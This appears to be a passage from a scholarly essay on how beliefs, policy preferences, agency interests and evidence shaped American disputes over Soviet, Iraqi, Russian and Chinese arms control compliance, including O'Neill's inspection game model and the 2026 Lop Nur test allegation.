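Jervis argued in 1968 that Americans disagreed over policy toward Moscow because they perceived Soviet intentions differently. By the late 1980s there had been enough disputes over treaty compliance to test whether his explanation applied to them too. People who distrusted Moscow usually also disliked the treaties, and many worked for agencies that the treaties constrained. When such a person concluded that the Soviets had cheated, their distrust, their policy views and their job could each explain the conclusion equally well. The useful evidence therefore comes from people whose beliefs about Moscow conflicted with their policy views or their agency's interests.

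### Images of Soviet compliance

Political scientists call a settled picture of another state an "image", and Guertner (1988), in *Three images of Soviet arms control compliance*, counted three. The disputes also show at least three expectations of Soviet conduct, which may not match Guertner's.

Some people expected Moscow to cheat as a matter of policy. Wallop held something close to this view. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that America's open politics forced Washington to comply, while Soviet secrecy and past violations left the United States without confidence that Moscow would. To someone with this view, an ambiguous act is probably part of a plan, and even one with little military value may be a test of what Washington will tolerate.

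Graybeal expected the Soviets to press every rule to its limit but seldom to break it, so when he saw a doubtful act, he looked for the loophole they had found in the treaty. The mildest view was that the Soviet Union was a cautious and sometimes clumsy bureaucracy whose doubtful acts were mostly lapses or misread signals. Hardly anyone held this view consistently. Even Pike and Rich, who looked for a lawful purpose for the Krasnoyarsk radar, thought the charge about encoded test data was probably justified.

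Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviets knowingly broke a clear rule, apparently to save money, fitted none of the three well.

In *Perceived Images*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Frei (1986) compared the official Soviet and American views of each other, deliberately leaving aside differences between groups within each country. These national views can't explain why Americans with the same satellite photographs disagreed with one another, though they may explain disputes between the two governments.

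### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Princeton, compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study the Carter administration, Reagan's second term, and Britain before the Second World War. She tested three accounts of how observers infer intentions. In the first, they judge by military strength. In the second, they rely on actions that require a real sacrifice, such as leaving a war, because a state that was only pretending would be unlikely to take them. In the third, which is her own, observers attend selectively. Leaders look to whatever fits their theories or makes a vivid personal impression, while intelligence agencies look to what they are best at measuring.

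The evidence fitted Yarhi-Milo's account best. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw a larger Soviet design, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity. They disagreed again over the invasion of Afghanistan, which Vance thought was mainly defensive. Carter, whose views had been between theirs, concluded after the invasion that Moscow was expansionist. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to a sense of personal betrayal, because Carter thought he had established a frank relationship with Brezhnev in Vienna six months before the invasion.

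Reagan and Shultz changed their minds in the other direction. By the summer of 1988 the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's political reforms had persuaded them that Soviet aims were different. Reagan also put great weight on his meetings with Gorbachev. Weinberger was unmoved, and wrote in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up "its long-term aggressive designs".

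Unlike the leaders they served, the intelligence agencies based their joint estimates of Soviet intentions mostly on the size and quality of Soviet forces. In the late 1970s the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' agencies thought they were expansionist. The agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly also expected more aggression. Yarhi-Milo found that some of this reasoning was circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates, and so counted their assumptions twice.

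Her study supports Jervis's point that officials with access to the same secrets still read Soviet conduct through different expectations. But she studied judgments of long-term political aims, not of treaty compliance, and she did not try to say who was right. Disagreement alone also does not show bias, because under Bayes' rule people with different priors should reach different conclusions. A better sign of bias is that no evidence changes a person's mind. Weinberger comes closest to this, but his private papers were still classified, so Yarhi-Milo relied on memoirs and interviews. He had also met Soviet leaders less often than Reagan and Shultz had, and their vivid impressions from those meetings may explain part of the difference between their views and his.

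Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, puts more weight on what the sender did. He studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington between 1955 and 1988, and found that Americans believed a signal when the Soviet leader had visibly risked his own position to send it, for instance by going against his military. He tested this explanation against one based on the observers' dispositions. If fixed images decided everything, such risks should have made little difference. By his classification, the Americans assessed five of the signals correctly and four incorrectly.

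One of the four was a Soviet disarmament proposal of 10 May 1955. According to SIPRI, it offered international control posts at ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields from the first stage of disarmament, a large concession to Western demands. The American delegate said the next day that the Soviet Union had "reversed its line". Washington nevertheless broke off the talks and later withdrew its own earlier positions. The American response does not look like a simple failure to notice a concession. Moscow also wanted Americans to see and believe every act Bowen studied, whereas compliance disputes usually begin with something it would rather not discuss.

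### Rival explanations and their tests

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, or at least predicts it more strongly:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about Soviet intent | People who change their minds about Moscow change their verdicts, even if their jobs and policies stay the same. |
| Support for or opposition to the treaties | Verdicts change when policy changes, without new evidence. |
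| Agency interests | An agency keeps its position when its leaders change, and officials change theirs when they move. |
| The cost of missing a violation | People agree on how likely cheating is but disagree about what to do. |
| Vague treaty language | People agree on the facts, and the dispute ends once negotiators clarify the rule. |

**Policy toward the treaties.** Concerns about verification can hide other objections. SIPRI cites an analysis that found Reagan administration officials publicly argued that a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unverifiable, when many of them opposed any ban. The tactic dates back at least to the first SALT talks. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, recalled that Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that they would almost certainly refuse.

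The SS-16 charge is probably the best evidence that policy or political pressure could change a verdict. In 1982 Perle said the charge went too far, despite his own distrust of Moscow. The administration made it in 1984, after pressure from Senate conservatives, although outside analysts knew of no new evidence since Perle's statement. Nobody has shown that officials had become more suspicious of Soviet aims in those two years.

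Other verdicts did not follow policy so closely. In 1988 Reagan was negotiating with Gorbachev and had come to trust him and take a friendlier view of Soviet aims, but that December his administration described the Krasnoyarsk violation in stronger terms than before. The agencies that drafted the reports may have changed course more slowly than the president, but the radar was also still standing, and by then hardly anyone doubted that it was illegal.

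Supporters of treaties can have the opposite incentive. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* used the naval agreements between the world wars to argue that democratic governments have political and bureaucratic reasons not to face violations. Senator Glenn had raised much the same worry about SALT II. Yet the Carter administration, which wanted more treaties, protested to Moscow about the size of Soviet nuclear tests and the alleged gas attacks in Laos. At first it protested privately, so its desire for treaties may have affected how publicly it complained more than what it believed.

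A long record does not necessarily separate these explanations. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the subject, reviewed 35 years of American assessments and found that Moscow's noncompliance closely tracked the global security environment. But the same pattern would appear if Soviet and Russian conduct had stayed constant and American officials had found more violations whenever relations were bad. To tell the two apart, a historian needs evidence of that conduct from sources other than the American assessments.

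**Agency interests.** SIPRI found some support for the idea that officials' positions depend on the agency they work for, because the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had historically accepted less than perfect verification more readily than the Pentagon had. But the difference narrowed when Reagan appointed people such as Eugene Rostow, Kenneth Adelman and Paul Nitze to arms control posts, even though the agencies' interests had not changed. The appointments do not show whether the newcomers' view of Moscow or of treaties mattered more, since Reagan's officials had taken a tough line on both.

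The nuclear weapons laboratories provide a cleaner test. They wanted to keep testing, and their scientists and administrators had long argued against a complete ban. In 1959 and 1960 opponents of a ban, trying to show that nobody could verify it, developed the idea of muffling an explosion inside a large underground cavity. Of several assessments in the 1980s of whether a ban was verifiable, Lawrence Livermore's was the most cautious. Yet the same laboratory found no evidence that the Soviets were exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Its interest in testing may have shaped its position on a future treaty, but did not lead it to find Soviet violations of an existing one.

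Agencies can also affect a dispute by influencing how evidence is collected, before anyone interprets it. In 1962 a fight between the CIA and the Air Force over control of U-2 reconnaissance flights over Cuba significantly delayed the discovery of the Soviet missile sites there. The CIA also had its own interest in treaty terms that made intelligence collection easier, whether or not they helped verification. Such interests can leave everyone with worse evidence without changing how much anyone trusts the Soviets.

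Perry (1977) wrote in *The Faces of Verification* that an agreement needs no means of verification if the parties trust each other sufficiently, or if violations would be obvious or would hardly matter. Two people who distrust Moscow equally can therefore disagree about a treaty because they differ on how much harm an undetected violation would do.

In 1976 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that the Biological Weapons Convention served American interests despite being difficult to verify, because biological weapons were of doubtful use. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush complained that the convention had no effective verification. Its text had not changed, but Washington had by then accused Moscow of breaking it, so officials may have raised their estimates of both the chance of cheating and the harm it would do.

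Differences in what people stood to lose better explain disputes over how to respond than disputes over what happened. Perle complained that some NATO allies did not take Soviet violations "as seriously as we do", although the allies agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. The 1988 White House debate over declaring a material breach is an even clearer example, because the participants worked for the same government and agreed on the facts and the law.

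Vague language alone does not explain the disagreements. If wording were the main problem, most disputes should have been legal ones, but O'Neill classified only a third of the twelve charges of 1987 as even partly legal. Clearer rules did end some arguments, as when SALT II set the SS-19 as the upper limit for light missiles. But vagueness gives people something to disagree about without determining which side they take. The Reagan administration and the Arms Control Association, for which Bunn and Rubin wrote, were on opposite sides of nearly all twelve charges, including the six factual ones.

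Either beliefs about Soviet intent or policy preferences could produce this regular division, and the two are hard to separate because each can cause the other. People who expect cheating have good reason to oppose treaties, but those who already oppose treaties also have reason to publicize cheating. Jervis treats it as suspicious when someone's unconnected beliefs all favor one policy, and by that test the division is suspicious on both sides.

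Still, people reached many verdicts that did not suit their politics. Wallop conceded that the SS-19 was not a direct violation, and Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke called the Krasnoyarsk radar one. These points of agreement between opponents mostly concerned whether the Soviets had broken a fairly clear rule. People remained divided over the purpose of Soviet actions and what Moscow would do next, which photographs and instruments did less to settle. Beliefs about Soviet intent therefore explain the dispute over battle management at Krasnoyarsk much better than they explain the charge that the radar was illegal. The beliefs must also be fairly specific to explain a disagreement, since Graybeal shared the critics' low view of Soviet motives but doubted that cheating would benefit the Soviets.

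### Why a better detector can leave more doubt

O'Neill's game model gives a reason Graybeal's position could be rational. In most accounts of verification, an observer has a prior belief and a detector then adds evidence. In O'Neill's model, the other side knows how good the detector is when it decides whether to cheat, so a better detector also changes the observer's prior.

The game has an observer and an inspectee, and proceeds as follows:

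1. The inspectee learns how much it would gain from cheating without being accused. Call this gain A. The observer does not know A, but in the example knows that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The inspectee cheats or complies.
3. The observer decides how much evidence she will require before accusing.
4. The detector signals "guilty" or "innocent", and may be wrong.
5. The observer accuses or does not, and both sides receive their payoffs.

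The observer gets a payoff of 1 if she leaves a complying inspectee alone, −1 if she fails to accuse a cheat, and 0 if she accuses, rightly or wrongly. A missed violation and a false accusation each leave her one point worse off than the right choice, so she does better to accuse when she thinks the probability of cheating is above 50%.

The inspectee gets 0 if it complies, whether or not the inspector accuses it. If it cheats, it gets A if she doesn't accuse it and −1 if she does. If h is the chance that she accuses a cheat, the expected payoff from cheating is A(1 − h) − h. This is better than complying only when A is greater than h/(1 − h).

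O'Neill then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. He does this for two detectors:

| | Original detector | Improved detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "guilty" if the inspectee cheated | .30 | .76 |
| Chance of "guilty" if it complied | .20 | .10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "guilty" signal | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Probability of cheating before the signal | .533 | .116 |
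| Probability of cheating after "guilty" | .632 | .50 |
| Probability of cheating after "innocent" | .50 | .034 |

The improved detector catches more cheats and raises fewer false alarms. Yet when it signals "guilty", the observer is less sure of guilt than she would have been with the old detector.

To see why, suppose that she accused every time the improved detector signaled "guilty". She would then accuse 76% of cheats, and cheating would be worthwhile only if A were above .76/.24, or about 3.2. A is never more than 1, so nobody would cheat. Every "guilty" signal would then be a false alarm, and she would do better to ignore it. But if she always ignored it, cheating would be worthwhile again.

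The two sides settle between these extremes, where a "guilty" signal leaves her exactly undecided. That signal multiplies the odds of cheating by 7.6, so the odds beforehand must be 1 to 7.6, a probability of 11.6%. She accuses on about 62% of "guilty" signals and never on "innocent" ones. A cheat then faces a 47% chance of accusation (.76 × .617), so cheating pays only when A is above .884. The chance of that is 11.6%, which matches the probability of cheating that leaves her undecided.

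With the original detector, the prior odds of cheating are .533/.467, or 1.14. A "guilty" signal multiplies them by 1.5, giving odds of 1.71, or a probability of 63.2%. The improved detector's signal is about five times as strong, but the prior odds are almost nine times lower, so the posterior falls. An observer who forgot that the inspectee knew about the improvement would keep the old prior of .533 and conclude from the new signal that cheating was about 90% likely. O'Neill calls this mistake "myopic thinking".

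The posterior settles at .50 because that is her threshold for acting. If the payoffs put the threshold at 25%, a "guilty" signal from the improved detector would leave her belief at 25%.

The inspector is still much better off with the improved detector. Cheating is rarer, alarms come 18% of the time instead of 25%, and when there is no alarm she can be almost certain that the inspectee complied. O'Neill lists her average payoff as .73 with the original detector and .89 with the improved one, but the payoffs he states give 0 and .77, which makes the case for the improved detector stronger. He seems to have added the missed violations where he should have subtracted them.

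O'Neill was answering officials who wanted verification to remove ambiguity. In 1981 Rostow, as director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised to seek provisions that would limit "the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". O'Neill argued that verification exists to deter violations and avoid false accusations, not to make the observer's decisions easy. A government that judged the two detectors by how sure it felt after an alarm would choose the worse one. He preferred the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations' standard of detecting militarily significant cheating in time to respond. He also warned that opponents could use the demand for certainty to block worthwhile agreements, because existing technology could not remove all doubt.

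In another of his examples, which uses different values, an improved detector slightly raises the probability of cheating, from .125 to .143. The observer becomes more cautious to take advantage of the detector's credible alarms, and the inspectee knows this. But the observer's false alarm rate also falls, from .238 to .103.

O'Neill's model can also clarify an old argument about a flash that a satellite detected near southern Africa in 1979, which resembled a nuclear explosion. Skeptics said the ocean there was too rough for anyone to choose it for a test. The model favors the skeptics over the possible reply that a government hiding a test would want an implausible site. In the model, making cheating more burdensome always makes it less likely and should make the observer require more evidence.

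These results depend on several assumptions. Only one side can cheat, and only the other inspects. Cheating and accusing are yes-or-no choices, so the model leaves out small violations and private queries of the kind the Standing Consultative Commission allowed. Both sides calculate correctly, know how good the detector is, and know each other's payoffs, except for the inspectee's gain from cheating. O'Neill meant the model to clarify the structure of such decisions, not to predict numbers, and he claimed that better detection can increase ambiguity, not that it always does.

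The assumption that a rival knows what the other side can detect often failed in practice. Washington would not tell Moscow which telemetry channels it could intercept, and a sensor cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Krasnoyarsk differed from the example in another way. Better satellites could not have deterred Soviet leaders who already expected the radar to be discovered and thought discovery would do them little harm.

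### Which disputes get settled

Historians can check a verdict only when the truth has come out, and those cases may not be typical. A confession can settle a case of guilt, as at Krasnoyarsk, but an innocent government's denial sounds the same as a guilty one's. Suppose 5 of 20 doubtful acts are violations. If later disclosures settle 3 of the 5 violations but only 3 of the 15 innocent acts, half of the settled cases will be violations, compared with a quarter of all the acts. Anyone who judged by the settled cases would think the suspicious reading was right twice as often as it was.

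The bias can also run the other way. A violation that nobody noticed never becomes a dispute, and one the Soviets hid well may still look innocent. Physical evidence is less one-sided than confession because it can either clear a state, as samples examined under a microscope can, or incriminate it, as a map of victims can. But it depends on access and surviving samples, and it shows what happened better than why.

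Soviet motives are especially hard to determine. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes the "paucity of documentary resources" from the Soviet Union and other key actors. Katayev's papers are valuable partly because there is so little like them, but they cover only the programs he dealt with. Yarhi-Milo studied only how Western democracies judged their adversaries because too little material was available on how governments such as the Soviet one judged theirs.

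The selection of cases adds to the problem. Koch and colleagues' case studies include Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, and Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Those are sensible choices for a book about responding to violations, but they can't show how often suspicions turn out to be wrong. The disputes in the American compliance reports are also a selected group, since analysts had presumably examined and dismissed many other Soviet activities without making that public.

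This selection probably makes beliefs look less important than they were. Disputes are easiest to settle when the evidence is strong, and strong evidence also leads people with different priors to agree. Beliefs could affect judgments most where the evidence stayed weak, as it did on the purpose of the SA-5 radar, and those judgments still can't be checked against a known answer.

Even a settled case is a poor test of one person's judgment. An observer who gave cheating a 30% chance was not necessarily wrong if the rival had cheated, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. To tell whether he was too trusting, a historian would need many of his numerical estimates and the outcome of each. Officials in these disputes usually wrote "likely", "probable" or "may be preparing" instead of giving numbers, so historians cannot calculate how often they should have been right.

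## Later disputes over Iraq, Russia and China, 2001 to 2026

If beliefs about a rival matter most when evidence is weak, better evidence should reduce their influence. By late 2002 international inspectors could enter Iraqi factories without notice, and by 2021 private researchers could search satellite pictures of the Chinese desert. This access settled some questions of fact, but it did less when observers expected concealment or were arguing about purpose.

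### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum alloy tubes. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs, and CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for this purpose. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought Iraq wanted them as casings for artillery rockets.

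The tubes were 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Iraq already had a rocket with those dimensions, made of the same alloy. The walls were too thick for a centrifuge, and workers would have had to remove a coating that protects rockets from corrosion. Iraq could perhaps have reworked the tubes into poor centrifuges. But the tubes were far more likely to match the rocket on every measurement if Iraq was buying rocket casings than if it was buying centrifuge rotors.

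CIA analysts relied on the secrecy of the purchase, the price and the tight manufacturing tolerances. Secrecy was weak evidence, because UN sanctions restricted such tubes whatever their use. Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that the tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. His own department's intelligence bureau had warned him days earlier that a comparable American rocket used the same alloy and similar tolerances. Tight tolerances were quite probable for a rocket, so he set the denominator of the likelihood ratio too low.

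The aluminum tubes were the main physical evidence in the October 2002 intelligence estimate, which concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department rejected that evidence but accepted the conclusion. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed both the evidence and the conclusion.

Analysts had good reasons to start from suspicion. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until 1995, it denied having made biological weapons, and it kept inspectors out from the end of 1998 until November 2002. American analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake.

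On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. His inspectors had studied Iraqi design documents, purchase records and samples, and could explain why the engineers had kept tightening the tolerances of the tubes. They found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Blix reported the same day that his teams had found no underground or mobile weapons plants. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, though it still could not account for all its old chemical and biological stocks.

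These reports changed few minds in Washington. Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong, and that his agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. Past failures are a legitimate reason to discount a clean inspection, but how much to discount it depends on how likely the inspectors were to miss a real program. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has a program, and that inspectors never find one where none exists. Finding nothing should lower her confidence to 64% if the inspectors had an 80% chance of finding a real program, but only to 86% if they had a 30% chance. Someone who assumes almost perfect concealment can therefore ignore almost any clean inspection. That assumption needed evidence from 2003 as well as 1991, especially since the inspectors were now checking sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested.

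The threshold for acting was also low. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 she did not want the smoking gun to be "a mushroom cloud". She also overstated the evidence, saying the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programs.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), Jervis argued that the belief in Iraqi weapons programs had been reasonable but that analysts had held it with far too much confidence. The belief was more plausible than the alternatives, largely because of Saddam Hussein's record, but analysts greatly overestimated how much the new evidence supported it. He thought better analysis would have produced a less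 certain estimate, not the opposite conclusion.

This is persuasive for the October 2002 estimate, but less so for March 2003. By then the inspectors had examined and explained the best physical evidence, and a careful analyst should have lowered her estimate of the nuclear program considerably, even if she still suspected hidden chemical weapons.

### The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

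The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In July 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials did not publicly give the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, until late 2017, after Russia had begun to deploy it.

In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed a long flight from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it did not restrict short flights from a mobile launcher. Either test could be innocent on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a missile with a forbidden range and a mobile launcher for it. The US accusation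 depended on knowing that both kinds of test had used the same missile.

The United States did not publish its tracking data or a list of the flights, because either might have revealed what its sensors could detect. It said it had given Moscow more in private, including the test history and the names of the companies involved. Outsiders therefore had to decide whether to trust Washington as well as what they thought of Moscow, and Washington's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons had given them a recent reason to doubt it.

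Russia first said that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After they named it, Russia acknowledged the missile, the 9M729, but denied that it had a forbidden range. On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed journalists and foreign military attachés outside Moscow what it said was the missile's launch canister, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. The officers said the 9M729 was about half a meter longer than an older, legal missile because it had a heavier warhead and better guidance, and that its range was 10 km shorter. The United States and several allies did not attend. The display could settle little anyway, because range depends largely on fuel and engine, which a closed canister hides.

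NATO's language hardened in stages. In December 2017 the allies said that the missile raised "serious concerns". In July 2018, after Russia had given no credible answer, they called a violation "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December 2018 their foreign ministers declared that Russia was in violation. By then the United States had shared more intelligence, and the Dutch government had told its parliament that it could confirm the violation from its own information. The Dutch confirmation was valuable because it did not require trusting an American summary.

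But the allies also had a political reason to agree. President Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty, and a common finding helped them avoid a public split. The order of events does not show how much each reason mattered. Policy preferences do not explain Washington's accusation well, since Obama's officials wanted to keep the treaty and had nothing to gain from finding a violation. Preferences explain the withdrawal better. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued for leaving years earlier, partly because the treaty did not bind China. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

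In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to make the charge, and Russia could have altered the missile after the treaty ended. Even so, such a flight would be much more likely if the Americans had been right about the design than if the missile's maximum range had really been 480 km.

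### China's silo fields

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers in California, used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in northwestern China. Within weeks, other analysts found a second field near Hami and a third in Inner Mongolia, bringing the total to roughly 300. China previously had only about 20 silos for its long-range missiles.

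No treaty limited Chinese silos, so nobody had to judge compliance. The fences, trenches and underground works showed that the structures were silos, and specialists hardly disputed this, although some Chinese internet users said they were a wind farm. Specialists argued over what China meant to put in the silos, and why.

Lewis suggested a shell game, in which China would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker had to target them all. The United States had considered a similar scheme in the 1970s. On this reading, the silos would protect a modest force against a first strike. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, instead called China's buildup a "strategic breakout". If China filled every silo with missiles carrying several warheads each, it could approach American warhead numbers.

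Beliefs about China's aims also shaped explanations of why it would want a larger force. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Hiim, Fravel and Trøan used Chinese military writings to argue that Chinese strategists feared American missile defenses and precision weapons might together prevent a retaliatory strike. Their argument fits the spiral model. Other analysts expected Beijing to use the larger force to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, which is closer to the deterrence model. The silos fit both accounts, because a force that can survive an attack also gives its owner more freedom to take risks.

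The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. That is too many for the smallest version of the shell game, but about two-thirds of the silos may still be empty. Commercial satellite images made the construction public early, so people with very different views of China agreed on the number of silos, but more images of silo lids will not show what Chinese leaders intend.

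### A small signal near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed but not ratified the treaty, which is not in force.

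Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT, about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. A few days later, in Geneva, Yeaw called it "a probable explosion", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

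The treaty's monitoring organization, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. Its head, Robert Floyd, said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more. Because these events were far below that level, he said the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the first did not mention the events.

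NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, also found the signal. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as is often the case when an explosion pushes outward in all directions. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the data come from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

The location is uncertain too. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that two close jolts can come from an explosion whose cavity then collapses, or from earthquakes. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 km apart. If they are accurate, the second event cannot be the collapse of a cavity left by the first. If they are badly wrong, which is possible with so little data, they do not tie either event to the test site.

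#### How large an explosion it could have been

DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which muffles explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. As in the earlier dispute over Soviet yields, the estimated size depends on a correction, in this case for muffling. NORSAR estimated the apparent yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, cited by Liang, put the muffling at a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and recorded a maximum of 70 in salt. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions.

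| Kind of cavity | Muffling factor | Actual yield for an apparent 3 to 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like | 5 to 10 | 15 to 150 |
| In hard rock | 20 to 40 | 60 to 600 |
| In salt | 70 | 210 to 1,050 |

The same signal could therefore come from an explosion of a few tonnes or about a thousand tonnes. Analysts disagree about which factor applies. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the area as a salt lake suited to decoupling, while Liang notes that China's known underground tests there took place in granite or other rock.

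A large nuclear test muffled by decoupling could produce a small seismic signal, but so could an ordinary earthquake or a quarry blast, so the signal's small size is not evidence of such a test. If American officials counted the weakness of the signal as confirmation that China had muffled a bomb, they would be repeating the error made about the pollen in yellow rain.

#### How common such signals are

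Kitov reprocessed three days of the CTBTO's data for a large region around the site, using a method that searches for faint copies of earlier events. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, although analysts had listed only one in the official catalog for those days. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most were mining or other industrial activity. Analysts had not checked the automatic results, and he does not identify the 09:18 event among them. But his work shows that small shocks are routine in the region.

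The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the Americans chose this event. If other intelligence had already pointed to a test on 22 June, an explosion-like signal near Lop Nur that day would be strong evidence of one. If analysts had instead searched years of records for such a signal, they could expect to find one even if China had carried out no tests in that period. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

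The other public evidence does little to settle this. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change at one group of tunnels. They noted that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in those tunnels without leaving visible signs. Osugi points out that nobody has announced finding radioactive particles or gases from an explosion. That counts only slightly in China's favor, because a small, deeply buried test might release none.

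#### What each side believed

China's recent conduct gives reason for suspicion. The Pentagon estimates that China has about 600 warheads and expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. China has conducted only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it would learn more from a new one. It has also dug tunnels and drilled shafts at Lop Nur. But it would also do this work if it only wanted to be ready in case others resumed testing, or if it was conducting experiments with no nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty allows.

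Yeaw argued that nations do not take such risks "without an expectation of significant gain". This could explain a Chinese test if one were established, but it is not evidence that China tested. Rodgers and Bermudez also consider an accident, since several American safety experiments unexpectedly produced a nuclear yield. They warn against assuming malice when incompetence could explain the event. An accidental yield would breach the ban but would not be deliberate cheating. They also point to a legal ambiguity, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, although Liang writes that the negotiators shared an understanding that the ban covers any self-sustaining chain reaction.

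Beijing called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. In October 2025 Trump had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the order just before making his accusation. It is reasonable to suspect that this policy shaped the charge, and the State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned any such test, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. But American concern predated Trump's order. A 2019 report had said that China probably carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, and PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, traces the intelligence assessments to the Biden administration. Trump's testing policy may explain when the United States announced the charge better than it explains why American officials suspected China.

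Governments and researchers without access to the secret evidence have mostly neither accepted nor rejected the American charge. PISM thought that the Americans might have misread a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment. SWP, a German institute, found the seismic evidence inconclusive in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* but urged Berlin to take the possibility of a violation seriously, partly because Beijing had offered no convincing explanation. That refusal to explain is weak evidence, because China keeps most of its nuclear program secret. But China could do more than deny the charge. Paul Richards, the seismologist who had testified about Soviet yields in 1986, told Science that China's dense network of seismometers must have recorded the event, and he wants Beijing to release the data.

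#### Talks and a new experiment

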